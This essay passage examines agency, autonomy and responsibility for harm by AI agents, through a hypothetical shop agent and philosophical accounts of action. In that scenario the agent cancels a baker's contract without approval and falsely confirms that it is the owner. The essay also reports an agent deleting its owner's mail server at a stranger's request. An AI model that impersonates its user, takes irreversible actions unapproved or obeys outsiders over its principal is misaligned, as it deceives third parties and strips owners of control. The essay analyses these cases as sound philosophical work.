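# Autonomy and Agency in AI Systems and Responsibility for the Harms They Cause

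## The three questions asked after an AI system causes harm

Besides answering questions, AI systems now send email, place orders, and write and run software, often for long stretches with nobody watching. When one of them does damage, people argue about whether the system acted or somebody merely used it, who should answer for the result, and whether anything similar has happened before. The arguments draw on philosophy, law and engineering, which use the same words with different meanings. "Agent", "autonomous" and "responsible" each have several senses, and a verdict on an incident can change when a speaker switches from one sense to another.

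In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small shop connects an AI agent to her email account, her bookkeeping software and the folder where she keeps her contracts. She types "Cut our costs" and goes on holiday. The agent goes through the invoices and finds that her baker charges more than a competitor. Her contract with the baker lets her cancel in writing with a week's notice, so the agent emails him from her address to cancel, writing in the first person and signing her name. Surprised, he writes back to ask whether this is really her, and the agent replies that it is. He lets a driver go. The owner learns of all this ten days later, when no bread arrives.

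One question is whether the agent cancelled the contract or the owner cancelled it using the agent as a tool. If she had sent the letter with a mail-merge program, nobody would say the program made the decision. But she did not write this letter, choose the baker or know that the letter existed. Philosophers disagree about what counts as an agent, and some of their theories include far simpler machines.

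One question is whether the system acted on its own. The user chose the goal and granted the access, but no human chose the means. Someone who says "it was only following instructions" is thinking of the goal, and someone who says "it went off and did this by itself" is thinking of the means, so both can be right about the same email.

False letters are an old kind of wrong, and a dishonest clerk could have taken every one of these steps. But the clerk would have meant to deceive the baker, and in this case there may be no person who did. New York City faced a milder version of this problem after it launched a chatbot called MyCity in 2024. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) recounts how the chatbot told business owners that they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips, although nobody at City Hall had programmed it to give that answer.

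### What the owner switched on

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) both say that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent. (Anthropic develops the Claude models; IMDA is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.) At the centre of an agent is a language model, a program that its developer has trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model cannot send an email by itself, but it can write a request in an agreed format, such as "send this message to this address", which ordinary software around the model then carries out. The functions it can request in this way are called its tools. In the shop, these are the mailbox, the bookkeeping program and the contracts folder.

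The instructions are also text. They include the owner's three words and probably a much longer text, which she has never seen, that the company selling the product adds to the start of every job. Memory is stored text that the software can give the model again later, so that work on Tuesday can continue from where it stopped on Monday.

A loop turns these parts into an agent. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a system that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a human. In the shop, the model's first output requests the invoices, and the software fetches them and adds them to the model's input. The next output requests the contract. By the time the baker's question arrives, the input holds the instruction to cut costs, the contract, the cancellation email and his reply. A short confirmation is the continuation that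 moves the task forward, even though nobody typed an instruction to impersonate her.

Anthropic illustrates the loop with a milder example, handling travel expenses. If expense software flags a hotel charge, Claude might stop to ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again. If the system had paused like that before sending the first email, or if the product had been more rigid, the shop owner could have deleted the draft. Anthropic's 2024 guide *Building effective agents* calls a system a workflow if code fixes its path in advance and an agent if the model directs its own process.

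IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, and the owner granted both. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much a human takes part. The harm to the baker required both. Without access to the mailbox, the agent could only have written a memo to the owner, however much autonomy it had. If it had the mailbox but had to follow a strict procedure, it would have sent only the letters that the procedure called for.

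Such a system involves several parties. The developer trains the model, and another company may have built that model into the product the owner bought. The owner is the operator, because she set the system running and gave it instructions and permissions, and she is also its user. In a supermarket chain, head office might operate the agent while a branch manager used it. The baker is a third party who agreed to none of it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined thirty widely used agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, so mistakes like the baker's about who was writing to him should be expected. The Index describes agents that businesses assemble on a vendor's platform as joint products of the platform and the business, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributed.

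An agent can also harm one party by obeying another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. The paper leaves open whether the owner, the person who made the request or the organisation that deployed the agent should be responsible. The shop case is simpler in this respect because only the owner gave an order.

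### Cause, blame and liability

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. In the shop, the owner's instruction, the agent's emails, the model's training and the vendor's decision to ship a product that sends emails without approval all contributed. The baker himself contributed to the driver's dismissal. Listing these causes is a necessary first step, but it does not establish who is to blame.

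Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* uses two examples to distinguish it from causation. A young child can cause an outcome but lacks the capacities that blame presupposes, so the child is not a moral agent, meaning a being that can grasp moral reasons and act on them. An adult who has those capacities may flip a switch and set off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She is a moral agent, but she has an excuse, so her blameworthiness is in doubt.

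Most people would put the shop's AI agent on the child's side of that divide, if anywhere. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) supports this view by arguing that moral responsibility requires an agent that can author commitments and be bound by them, which a model that generates text by predicting one fragment after another cannot do. If that is right, the agent is one of the causes of the baker's trouble but is never to blame for it. A critic could answer that describing how the model works does not settle whether it can make commitments, just as describing neurons does not settle whether the baker can make a promise. The critic would still need some positive reason to think that the model makes commitments.

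Legal liability is a separate question of whether the law requires someone to pay, repair the damage or be punished. A court might order the owner to compensate the baker without blaming her. Farrar reports a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, to treat AI systems somewhat as medieval English law treated dogs. That law classified animals by how dangerous they were and whether anyone controlled them, without judging them morally. Under the proposal, if a low-risk system had a clear owner, the owner would have to remedy any harm it caused. Blame can also exist without liability. If the contract accepted any notice sent from the owner's address, the baker might have no legal claim even though the email contained a lie.

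Official documents also use "responsibilities" to mean tasks assigned before any harm occurs. IMDA allocates them among an organisation's leaders, product teams, security staff and users, who must limit the agent's access to data, test it and report faults. Neglecting one of these duties is often good evidence of blame for a later harm, but it is not the same as being to blame. Allocating the duties does not settle legal liability either. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the framework is voluntary and that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

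### Control and knowledge

The usual tests for blame are very old. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that people praise and blame what is voluntary and pardon what is involuntary, meaning things that "take place under compulsion or owing to ignorance". An act is forced, in a modern translation of *Book 3*, "when the starting-point of the motion is external". Aristotle also listed the particulars a person may not know, including what he is doing, whom he is acting on, with what instrument and to what end.

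Philosophers now speak of a control condition and an epistemic condition, meaning one about knowledge. They usually hold that blame requires both and that the two together are enough, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* records that a minority, including Alfred Mele and Neil Levy, treat knowledge as a component of control. The minority view has some appeal for AI agents, because a stop button gives the shop owner little control over an email she does not know about.

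The owner had control earlier. She could have withheld the mailbox or required her own approval before anything went out, but she kept control only of the goal. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, including sending communications. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* likewise says that humans should keep control over how their goals are pursued, particularly before high-stakes decisions.

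The question of knowledge is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things of which a blameworthy person must, at least on a first pass, be aware: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. The owner knew that she was starting a cost-cutting program, but not that she was starting a deception. How much this excuses her depends on how specific her foresight had to be, which philosophers dispute. Some require a belief that an event of exactly this kind might follow, others require only a belief that somebody might come to harm, and many ask only what the person could reasonably have foreseen. She has an excuse on the strictest view, but a weaker one on the others, because she gave the program access to her mailbox and a vague order, then left the country.

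Ignorance can also be a person's own fault. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses what he thinks is a light switch at the gym where he works, starts a treadmill and breaks Mary's arm. If he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, his ignorance would not clearly excuse him. The owner did something similar when she clicked through the permissions screen. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that John deserves blame for discarding the booklet only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong. If he did not, one must look for a still earlier fault. Applied strictly, this argument would excuse many people who seem guilty. Its opponents reply that a person can be blameworthy without having the relevant belief in mind at the time. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy still seems blameworthy, and so might an owner who once read that these products send mail unprompted but was not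 thinking of it on the day she left.

The developer's position is nearly the reverse of the baker's. Anthropic writes that agents acting with less oversight have more room to misread what users intend, so a developer can readily foresee this type of accident, but it has never heard of this baker. When everyone has only partial control and knowledge, some writers see a "responsibility gap". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the term to Andreas Matthias in 2004, though whether such gaps exist is disputed.

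Passing the two tests would not show that the agent itself is responsible, because the tests are for identifying excuses, and only a being already open to blame needs an excuse. On a shallow reading, the agent does pass both, since nobody forced its choice of baker from outside, and the model's input included the contract, the baker's question and the owner's name. Aristotle allowed that animals and children act voluntarily but denied that they make choices in the full sense, so even for him passing would not have been enough.

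### Three meanings of "autonomous"

The word "autonomy" first described Greek city-states that governed themselves, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. Immanuel Kant applied the idea to the will. In the encyclopedia's account, Kant called it heteronomy when someone follows a principle because a ruler or a pastor lays it down, and autonomy when someone obeys a law that he gives himself. That law must be one that a person could consistently will for everybody.

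Personal autonomy is a broader and less lofty idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. Most accounts require some competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and some authenticity, often the ability to reflect on one's desires and endorse them. A person can be autonomous in general but lack autonomy in one area, as an addicted smoker does. A person's autonomy also gives others a reason not to run her affairs for her own good.

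Engineers use "autonomy" differently. For Anthropic, it is roughly the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. Staufer and colleagues use the word only for automation without a human in the loop, and say they do not mean "independent volition". They give the same warning about verbs like "choose" and "pursue", which they use as shorthand for computation. "Pretend" needs that caution too. The email misled the baker whatever went on inside the model, but saying that the agent *pretended*, in the full sense, credits it with an intention.

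The shop's agent clearly had autonomy in the engineers' sense, since it chose and took its own steps for ten days with no human input. Those ten days are not evidence for or against autonomy in Kant's sense. For that, the agent would have had to ask whether everyone could cancel contracts by false signature (nobody could, because signatures would soon be worthless) and hold itself to the answer, even if that meant losing the savings. Nothing in the run required it to do this. If the model had refused to impersonate her, there would at least be a case for Kantian autonomy to argue about. One side would point out that the refusal came from training, and the other would reply that the baker's honesty came from his upbringing.

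The case also involves the personal autonomy of the owner and the baker. The owner lost some authority over her own affairs when a letter she had never seen was sent on her behalf. The baker made a decision about his business based on a lie.

Autonomy in the engineers' sense is easy to change, which shows how little it has to do with self-government. Anthropic treats it as a feature of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product, rather than a fixed property of the model. New users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let the system run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The shop owner could have made her agent far less autonomous by ticking a box that held every email for her approval. If she insisted on signing each of a human bookkeeper's letters herself, he would have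 hardly any autonomy in the engineers' sense, but he could still refuse to write the lie.

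## What makes a system an agent

People disagree about what it takes for a system to do something, rather than just have something happen in it. So they wonder whether the shop's AI agent did anything when it wrote the lie to the baker, though nobody would wonder this about the bookkeeper if he had written it.

Some of this disagreement is only about words. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that computer scientists define agency differently from lawyers and economists. For a lawyer, an agent is roughly someone who acts on another's behalf, as an estate agent does when selling a house. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), AI researchers also set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to human beings. But even philosophers who ask only what acting is disagree about machines as simple as a thermostat.

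### Acting for a reason

The strictest accounts of agency start from human action. In the 1950s, Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if one can sensibly ask the person why she did it and expect a reason in reply. Someone working a pump can say that she wants to fill the tank, whereas someone who sneezes can only give a cause, such as pepper. Anscombe also noted that one movement can be described in many ways and may be intentional under only some of those descriptions. The woman at the pump may also be wearing out the handle, but she isn't doing that intentionally if she doesn't know it is happening.

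Donald Davidson added in 1963 that the reason has to cause the movement, though Anscombe resisted treating reasons as causes. For Davidson, a reason consists of something the person wants and a belief that the act will help to get it. He argued that reasons must be causes because people can have a good reason for doing something and yet do it for a different one. A man may want to annoy his neighbour and know that mowing the lawn at seven will do it, yet mow at seven only because he has a train to catch. On Davidson's view, the train is his real reason because his desire to catch it caused him to mow then.

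Davidson himself later found a problem with this. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and believes that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he did not let go on purpose. So the reason has to cause the movement in the right way, and philosophers have never agreed on what that way is.

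Applying this to the shop would require finding something in the model that amounts to wanting lower costs and something that amounts to believing that a "yes" will satisfy the baker, then showing that these produced the "yes". Asking the agent would not settle the matter, because a language model can give a plausible reason for an output whether or not that reason helped produce it. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, note that some philosophers of action see the appeal to mental states as a defect, particularly for non-living systems, and prefer to rely on observable behaviour.

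### Treating a system as if it had goals

Daniel Dennett offered the best-known way of avoiding the search for inner states. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behavior well by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. He called this method the intentional stance. He contrasted it with the physical stance, which is prediction from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which is prediction from how the system was designed to work.

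*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly give the path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained. The thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For the game-playing computer, the paper uses the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays well just by reacting to the board, even without the program's search through future moves. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words and predicts a great deal.

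The shop's agent resembles AlphaGo in this respect. Someone who had read the owner's instruction but knew nothing about language models could have guessed that the agent's reply to the baker would let the cancellation stand.

Critics object that usefulness is the wrong kind of evidence. A being that could calculate the effect of every number in the network would not need to talk about wanting, and it seems odd that whether a machine has goals should depend on how well its observers can calculate. Dennett answered that such a being would still miss a real pattern in the behaviour. Jon Bowen argues similarly, in the essay collection *AI & Agency* by Newman, Birhane and colleagues (2019), that goal-directed behaviour is a real kind of behaviour, recognisable by the way it reorganises itself around obstacles. A dropped object stops when it reaches the ground, but a person who wants to get further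 down can fetch a shovel. One could test the shop's agent by making the first cancellation email bounce. If the agent then looked up another address in the old invoices, it would be reorganising its behaviour around an obstacle in the same way.

Osonde Osoba, in the same collection, sees a different use for the concept. He describes agency as close to a useful fiction that lets people assign responsibility cleanly to things that can change their conduct in response to outside influence. On that view, the important question about the shop's agent is whether correcting it changes what it does.

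### Agents without minds

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) describes moral agents that need no mental states. It defines an agent as a system that is interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can also change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it gets from one state to the next).

A system has these properties only at a "level of abstraction", meaning relative to the features an observer has chosen to look at. Suppose the shop owner looks only at messages and bookkeeping entries. She sees the agent react to the baker's letter and start on the delivery costs one afternoon when nobody has written. If it has stored a note that drivers never answer before noon, she also sees it stop writing to them in the morning. At her level it is an agent. An engineer who looks at every call to the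 model sees a program that produces nothing until some software sends it text, and whose internal numbers never change, so at the engineer's level the model is neither autonomous nor adaptable.

Floridi and Sanders then define morality as a threshold on the chosen features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if some action violates it. If the threshold rules out lying about who sent a message, the shop's agent is evil, whatever went on inside it. (One violation is enough, so by this rule there are not many good people either.)

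Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility, so they do not conclude that anyone should blame the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains this with their example of dogs. A dog may help save someone's life or damage someone's property, and people correct or punish dogs without holding them morally responsible. In the same way, people could modify or delete a badly behaved program without first finding a guilty human. This is convenient, but someone who has deleted the program may feel that the matter is closed and stop looking for the human. A reply to Floridi and Sanders, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), criticizes them for not exploring whether a program that rewrites itself could ever release its designer from responsibility.

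### Organisms and profiles

Accounts from biology set a different kind of condition. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition that Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. An agent must be an individual, with a boundary between itself and its surroundings. It must be the source of its own actions, unlike a wall that falls because a wrecking ball hits it. And it must have goals or norms by which it regulates its interactions with the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues included adapting to those goals under norms, but Abel and colleagues list it as a fourth condition.

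It is easy to see where norms could come from in living things. A bacterium that swims away from food will die, so swimming towards food is better for the bacterium itself, not just in an observer's opinion. *A Matter of Time* (2026) develops a theory along these lines, in which an autonomous system regenerates the constraints that hold it together, and agency means adjusting its exchanges with the environment in anticipation. The agent in the shop did not sustain itself in this way. High costs were bad for the owner, but the agent would have run just as well. If norms have to come from keeping oneself in existence, current AI agents have none.

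It is less clear why this should decide whether the agent cancelled a contract. A salaried manager can cancel one without caring whether the firm survives. A defender of the biological view would say that the manager is alive and has his own norms, which he could set against the firm's.

Several recent writers treat agency as a matter of degree along multiple dimensions, rather than as something a system either has or lacks. Leonard Dung gives each system an agency profile with five dimensions, which Ranisch and Salloch list as goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (the ability to act for reasons). Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel use four dimensions. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use seven, including representing the environment, planning, and learning from expectations that turn out wrong. They call a sponge larva an agent with a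 low profile. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on the reef. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. The larva differs from a grain of sand drifting along the same path because the larva's movement serves a task.

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook uses eight dimensions of agency to rate a video recommender trained to maximise the time people spend watching. It scores very high on goal-directedness and on the coordination of its parts, and fairly high on learning. It scores lower on autonomy, since it acts only when a user turns up, and very low on having a body and on reflecting on its own goals. Crook argues that people recognise agents largely by features such as a body and self-started movement, whereas much of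 what makes an agent hard to deal with is its ability to learn and pursue goals. A system that has these abilities but lacks the recognisable features can work against its users without their noticing. The baker in the shop made a different mistake, recognising an agent at once but thinking it was the owner.

A profile of a system's agency gives more information than a verdict on whether it is an agent, but sometimes people need the verdict. If a baker's contract is cancelled, a profile such as "high on planning, low on embodiment" does not establish who cancelled it unless somebody also decides which dimensions matter for cancelling contracts.

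### Johnson's objection

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), defends the older picture. She breaks the standard theory of action down into five conditions:

1. The agent has internal states, including beliefs, desires and an intending to act.
2. There is some outward behaviour.
3. The internal states cause that behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone who can benefit or suffer from it.

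She grants computers all of these except the first. When a program turns off a life-support machine, states inside the computer cause an outward event, and the event harms a patient. But she argues that computers do not have mental states, and that even if one called some of their states mental, none would be an intending to act, because intending to act arises from an agent's freedom.

Johnson distinguishes computers from rocks, however, because people make artefacts on purpose, and what the designer meant an artefact to do remains part of it when somebody else uses it. She therefore considers computers moral entities, though not moral agents, and wants people to evaluate the designer, the artefact and the user together. On this view, the shop's email would be a single human action in which the agent was a component. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers use a different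 term, which suggests that computers stand in for somebody else.

Floridi and Sanders could reply that Johnson has picked the level of abstraction that gives her answer. At a level that shows only behaviour, we cannot see intentions in humans either. Johnson responds that levels which separate the machine from the people who design and use it are irrelevant to the question. She seems right that a description which leaves out the owner cannot show that the owner was not involved. But we can include the owner and still find that the owner did not choose the baker.

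Another reply is about freedom. People did not choose their dispositions either, as the example of the baker's upbringing suggests. Some philosophers think the cases differ. Hakli and Mäkelä, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that being engineered and programmed undermines the autonomy that moral agency requires. That argument was easier to make when programmers wrote the rules a program followed, but no engineer wrote a rule to reassure bakers. This weakens the claim that the machine carries out its designers' intentions, although Johnson can still say that people built it, sold it and switched it on.

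Dennett went furthest, holding that a machine could in principle meet the conditions for moral agency. It would need beliefs about its own beliefs, like those HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, appears to have. Whether anyone could rightly blame such a machine is a separate dispute.

### A mouse on ice

All these accounts leave a lot to judgment, and some researchers have tried to replace part of it with a test. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (the rule that gives its action in each situation) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* adopts this definition under the name "functional agency". The definition distinguishes having an effect from aiming at it. A rock may block a pipe perfectly, but it would be no bigger if the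 pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to make a profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more careful with money.

In the paper's simplest example, a mouse sits in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A mouse that sets off to the right can get the cheese by arriving on the right and finding it there, or by sliding left and finding it there instead:

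0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

A mouse that sets off to the left has a 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30 chance of getting cheese. A mouse that wants cheese should go right.

A clockwork mouse that always goes right would behave the same way, so observation alone can't distinguish it from the real mouse. The experimenter therefore lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and repeats the trial until the mouse has had a chance to learn this. The change swaps the chances of reaching the cheese by heading left and by heading right, so the real mouse switches to the left while the clockwork mouse keeps going right. She can also keep the cheese's original probabilities and change the ice so that the mouse ends up on the side it intended only a quarter of the time. Setting off to the left is then the best way to end up on the right, and the real mouse again switches to the left.

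In a further experiment, the mouse gets cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up. It then stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into algorithms that use the results of many such experiments to work out which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the algorithms are correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

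Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because if somebody rewired its heater to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The policy cannot adapt after training, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

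A language model's internal numbers are frozen too, but it can receive new information as text. Kenton and colleagues remark that humans are easy to test because one can tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed, and one can tell the shop's agent too. If the contract had imposed a penalty larger than the savings, the agent would probably have left the baker alone. Both the agent and the mouse could be described as applying a fixed rule to a different input rather than changing their policy, since the mouse's brain also has some fixed way of learning from trials. Where the rule ends and the input begins depends on how one models the system, and Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the model includes.

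### Betting on agent or device

Orseau and colleagues tried to turn Dennett's stances into a calculation that needs only a record of what a system did. It compares two kinds of hypothesis. A device hypothesis gives a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right when there is a wall in front". An agent hypothesis gives a goal and predicts whatever would serve that goal, with some allowance for mistakes. Bayes' rule then tells an observer how to update her opinion:

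odds after watching = odds before watching × (probability of the behaviour if agent ÷ probability of the behaviour if device)

Suppose a system chooses between left and right ten times and moves toward the exit each time. The agent hypothesis, that the system is heading for the exit, assigned each of these choices a probability of 0.9. The device hypothesis predicts no better than a coin toss and assigned each a probability of 0.5. The probability of all ten choices is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, if the system is an agent, and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, if it is a device. The first is about 357 times the second, so an observer who began with even odds should now put the odds that the system is an agent at about 357 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. If one of the ten choices had been away from the exit, the odds would be only about 40 to 1.

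The result depends on how likely the observer initially thought it was that the thing was an agent. If she started at 1%, the same ten choices raise the odds to about 3.6 to 1, or 78%. If she started at one in a thousand, they raise the probability to only 26%, and she should still bet that it is a device. Ten more choices of the same kind would convince her, because they would multiply the odds again by the same factor.

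More data will not help, though, if she has picked a weak alternative explanation. The system might, for example, be following the left-hand wall, a rule that would have given each of the ten choices a probability of 0.8. Compared with that explanation, the evidence for an agent falls from 357:1 to (0.9 ÷ 0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2:1, even though the system's behaviour is the same. People who cannot think of a good mechanical explanation will therefore tend to conclude that a system is an agent.

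Orseau and colleagues averaged over many possible devices and goals instead of relying on single hypotheses like these, and gave agents and devices equal weight at the start. In their experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds that it was an agent were about 940 to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, a trip that needed only 36, the odds rose to nearly 100,000 to 1, because the route was hard to explain as a set of reflexes. The odds overwhelmingly favoured a device when the triangle ran in circles, and also when it followed the walls, although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid them. When it moved randomly, the probability that it was a device was 92%. A triangle that set off for one balloon and then turned towards another looked like an agent only when the model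 allowed agents to change their goals.

Deciding how much weight to give each possible device or goal also requires a prior. Orseau and colleagues discuss one that favours short descriptions that are quick to compute. This prior can penalise devices so heavily that everything may look like an agent, so they suggest handicapping the agents to compensate. That may be sensible, but it means the people running the test already have some idea of what the answer should look like.

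Kenton and colleagues object that if a system only ever makes one two-way choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten it. They also object that the method may count the rock in the pipe as an agent, because it considers only what the system actually did. Their own test avoids both problems, but it requires someone to change the system's environment and let the system find out about the change. This is difficult after a harm has happened, though less so with software than with people, because an investigator can run the same agent again in a copy of the shop with a different contract in the folder.

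### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues argue that no one can measure agency without making choices like these, because each of the four conditions requires a decision from the observer.

The boundary between a system and its surroundings can shift. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick might count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a system is the source of its action depends on the choice of variables. Goals are a bigger problem, since one can find a goal for anything. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, if a system gets a reward of zero whatever it does, then everything it does is optimal, so that reward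 is consistent with any behaviour. Some further principle has to rule that goal out. Whether a program that gives a fixed response to each situation adapts depends on whether any change of output counts as adaptation or only a change in the program.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these choices a reference frame, and conclude that one can measure agency only relative to a frame. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but the law has good reasons to measure it relative to the road, and a driver cannot avoid a fine by choosing another frame. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one might prefer frames that predict or explain well, and a frame chosen for that reason is not arbitrary.

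### A thermostat, a chess engine and an AI agent

The accounts disagree even about familiar machines. Dennett himself treats the thermostat as a borderline case, as do Kenton and colleagues, but most of the other entries come from applying the definitions. The chess engine considered here searches through possible moves, and the AI agent is like the one in the shop.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess engine | Current AI agent |
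|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: beliefs and desires cause the behaviour | No | No, unless rating positions counts as wanting to win | Disputed |
| Dennett: assuming goals predicts it well | Borderline | Yes | Yes |
| Floridi and Sanders: interactive, autonomous, adaptable | No, it cannot change its own rules | Only if it learns from its games | Yes at the owner's level, no at the engineer's |
| Barandiaran, if norms must come from self-maintenance | No | No | No |
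| Dung: a profile | Low on nearly everything | High on planning, little effect beyond the board | High on planning and efficacy, disputed on intentionality |
| Johnson: a moral agent with intendings to act | No | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues: would adapt to changed effects | No, but yes together with its designers | Yes, if its search uses the changed rules | Yes, if the change shows up in its input |
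| Orseau and colleagues: agent or device predicts better | About even | Agent | Probably agent |
| Abel and colleagues: relative to a frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

In the last column, the firm noes come from accounts that require a mind or a living body, and the yeses come from accounts that look at behaviour. Two people can therefore agree about everything that happened in the shop and still disagree about whether the AI "did" it. A yes may also not raise any question of responsibility, since the chess engine gets several and people don't generally worry about who should answer for its moves.

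### Where the agent ends

Even if the shop's agent does qualify as an agent, it is unclear what that agent is. It might be the model alone, the model together with its tools, memory and instructions, or all the copies of the model that worked on the job.

The model alone could not have sent the email, and while it was writing to the baker it was probably also helping students in other countries with chemistry. One could draw the agent's boundary even more tightly. Abel and colleagues cite Nan Jiang's observation that one may count a learning program's random number generator as part of the agent or its environment. Language models usually choose each fragment of text partly at random. If the generator belongs to the environment, the model only supplied the probabilities, and the environment determined the "yes".

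It is more natural to say that the model with its tools wrote to the baker, because that system had the mailbox, the contract and the instruction. But the owner put this agent together when she connected her accounts, so "the agent did it" refers to something she partly made.

Drawing the boundary badly can also hide a system's goal. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design for learning programs, in which one part, the critic, estimates the reward for each action and another, the actor, chooses actions based on those estimates. A detailed diagram with two agents and a coarse one with a single agent are both accurate. But it is easy to draw a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent, and anyone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence the reward.

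It is harder to decide whether a group is an agent. Ranisch and Salloch describe a hypothetical case in which a network of AI agents cares for a patient with pelvic pain, with separate agents for general practice, radiology, surgery, scheduling and insurance advice. They say that the network acts in such a case. Chai and Railton likewise allow that a group of agents can itself be an agent.

Suppose the shop's software had divided the work between two copies of the model. The first copy reads the contracts, decides to drop the baker, and passes a note to the second, which handles the mail, saying that the owner has cancelled and that the baker may want confirmation. The second copy tells the baker "yes, it's me", with nothing in its input to suggest that the owner is unaware of the cancellation. The first copy has that information but never writes to the baker. If anything deceives the baker,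 it is the two copies together. This also happens in human organisations, when the person who signs a letter does not know what the person who drafted it knew.

Sharing a goal is not enough to make the copies a single agent. The algorithm of Kenton and colleagues treats decisions that serve the same goal as belonging to one agent, so in one of their examples it counts a human and a robot helper with the same goal as one agent instead of two. By the same logic, the shop owner and her software would be one agent, since both were working to cut costs. Kenton and colleagues treat the human and robot result as an error, and suggest that a condition on how an agent's decisions depend on one another might correct it.

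To prevent the next false letter, it may be more useful to find where a change would have stopped this one. If the model writes false confirmations in every shop, the developer has to retrain it, which will affect all its users. If the trouble came from a vague instruction and an open mailbox, the owner or the vendor can fix it. If it came from the note that one copy passed to another, retraining the model might achieve nothing, because each copy responded reasonably to the information it had.

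### Goals of its own

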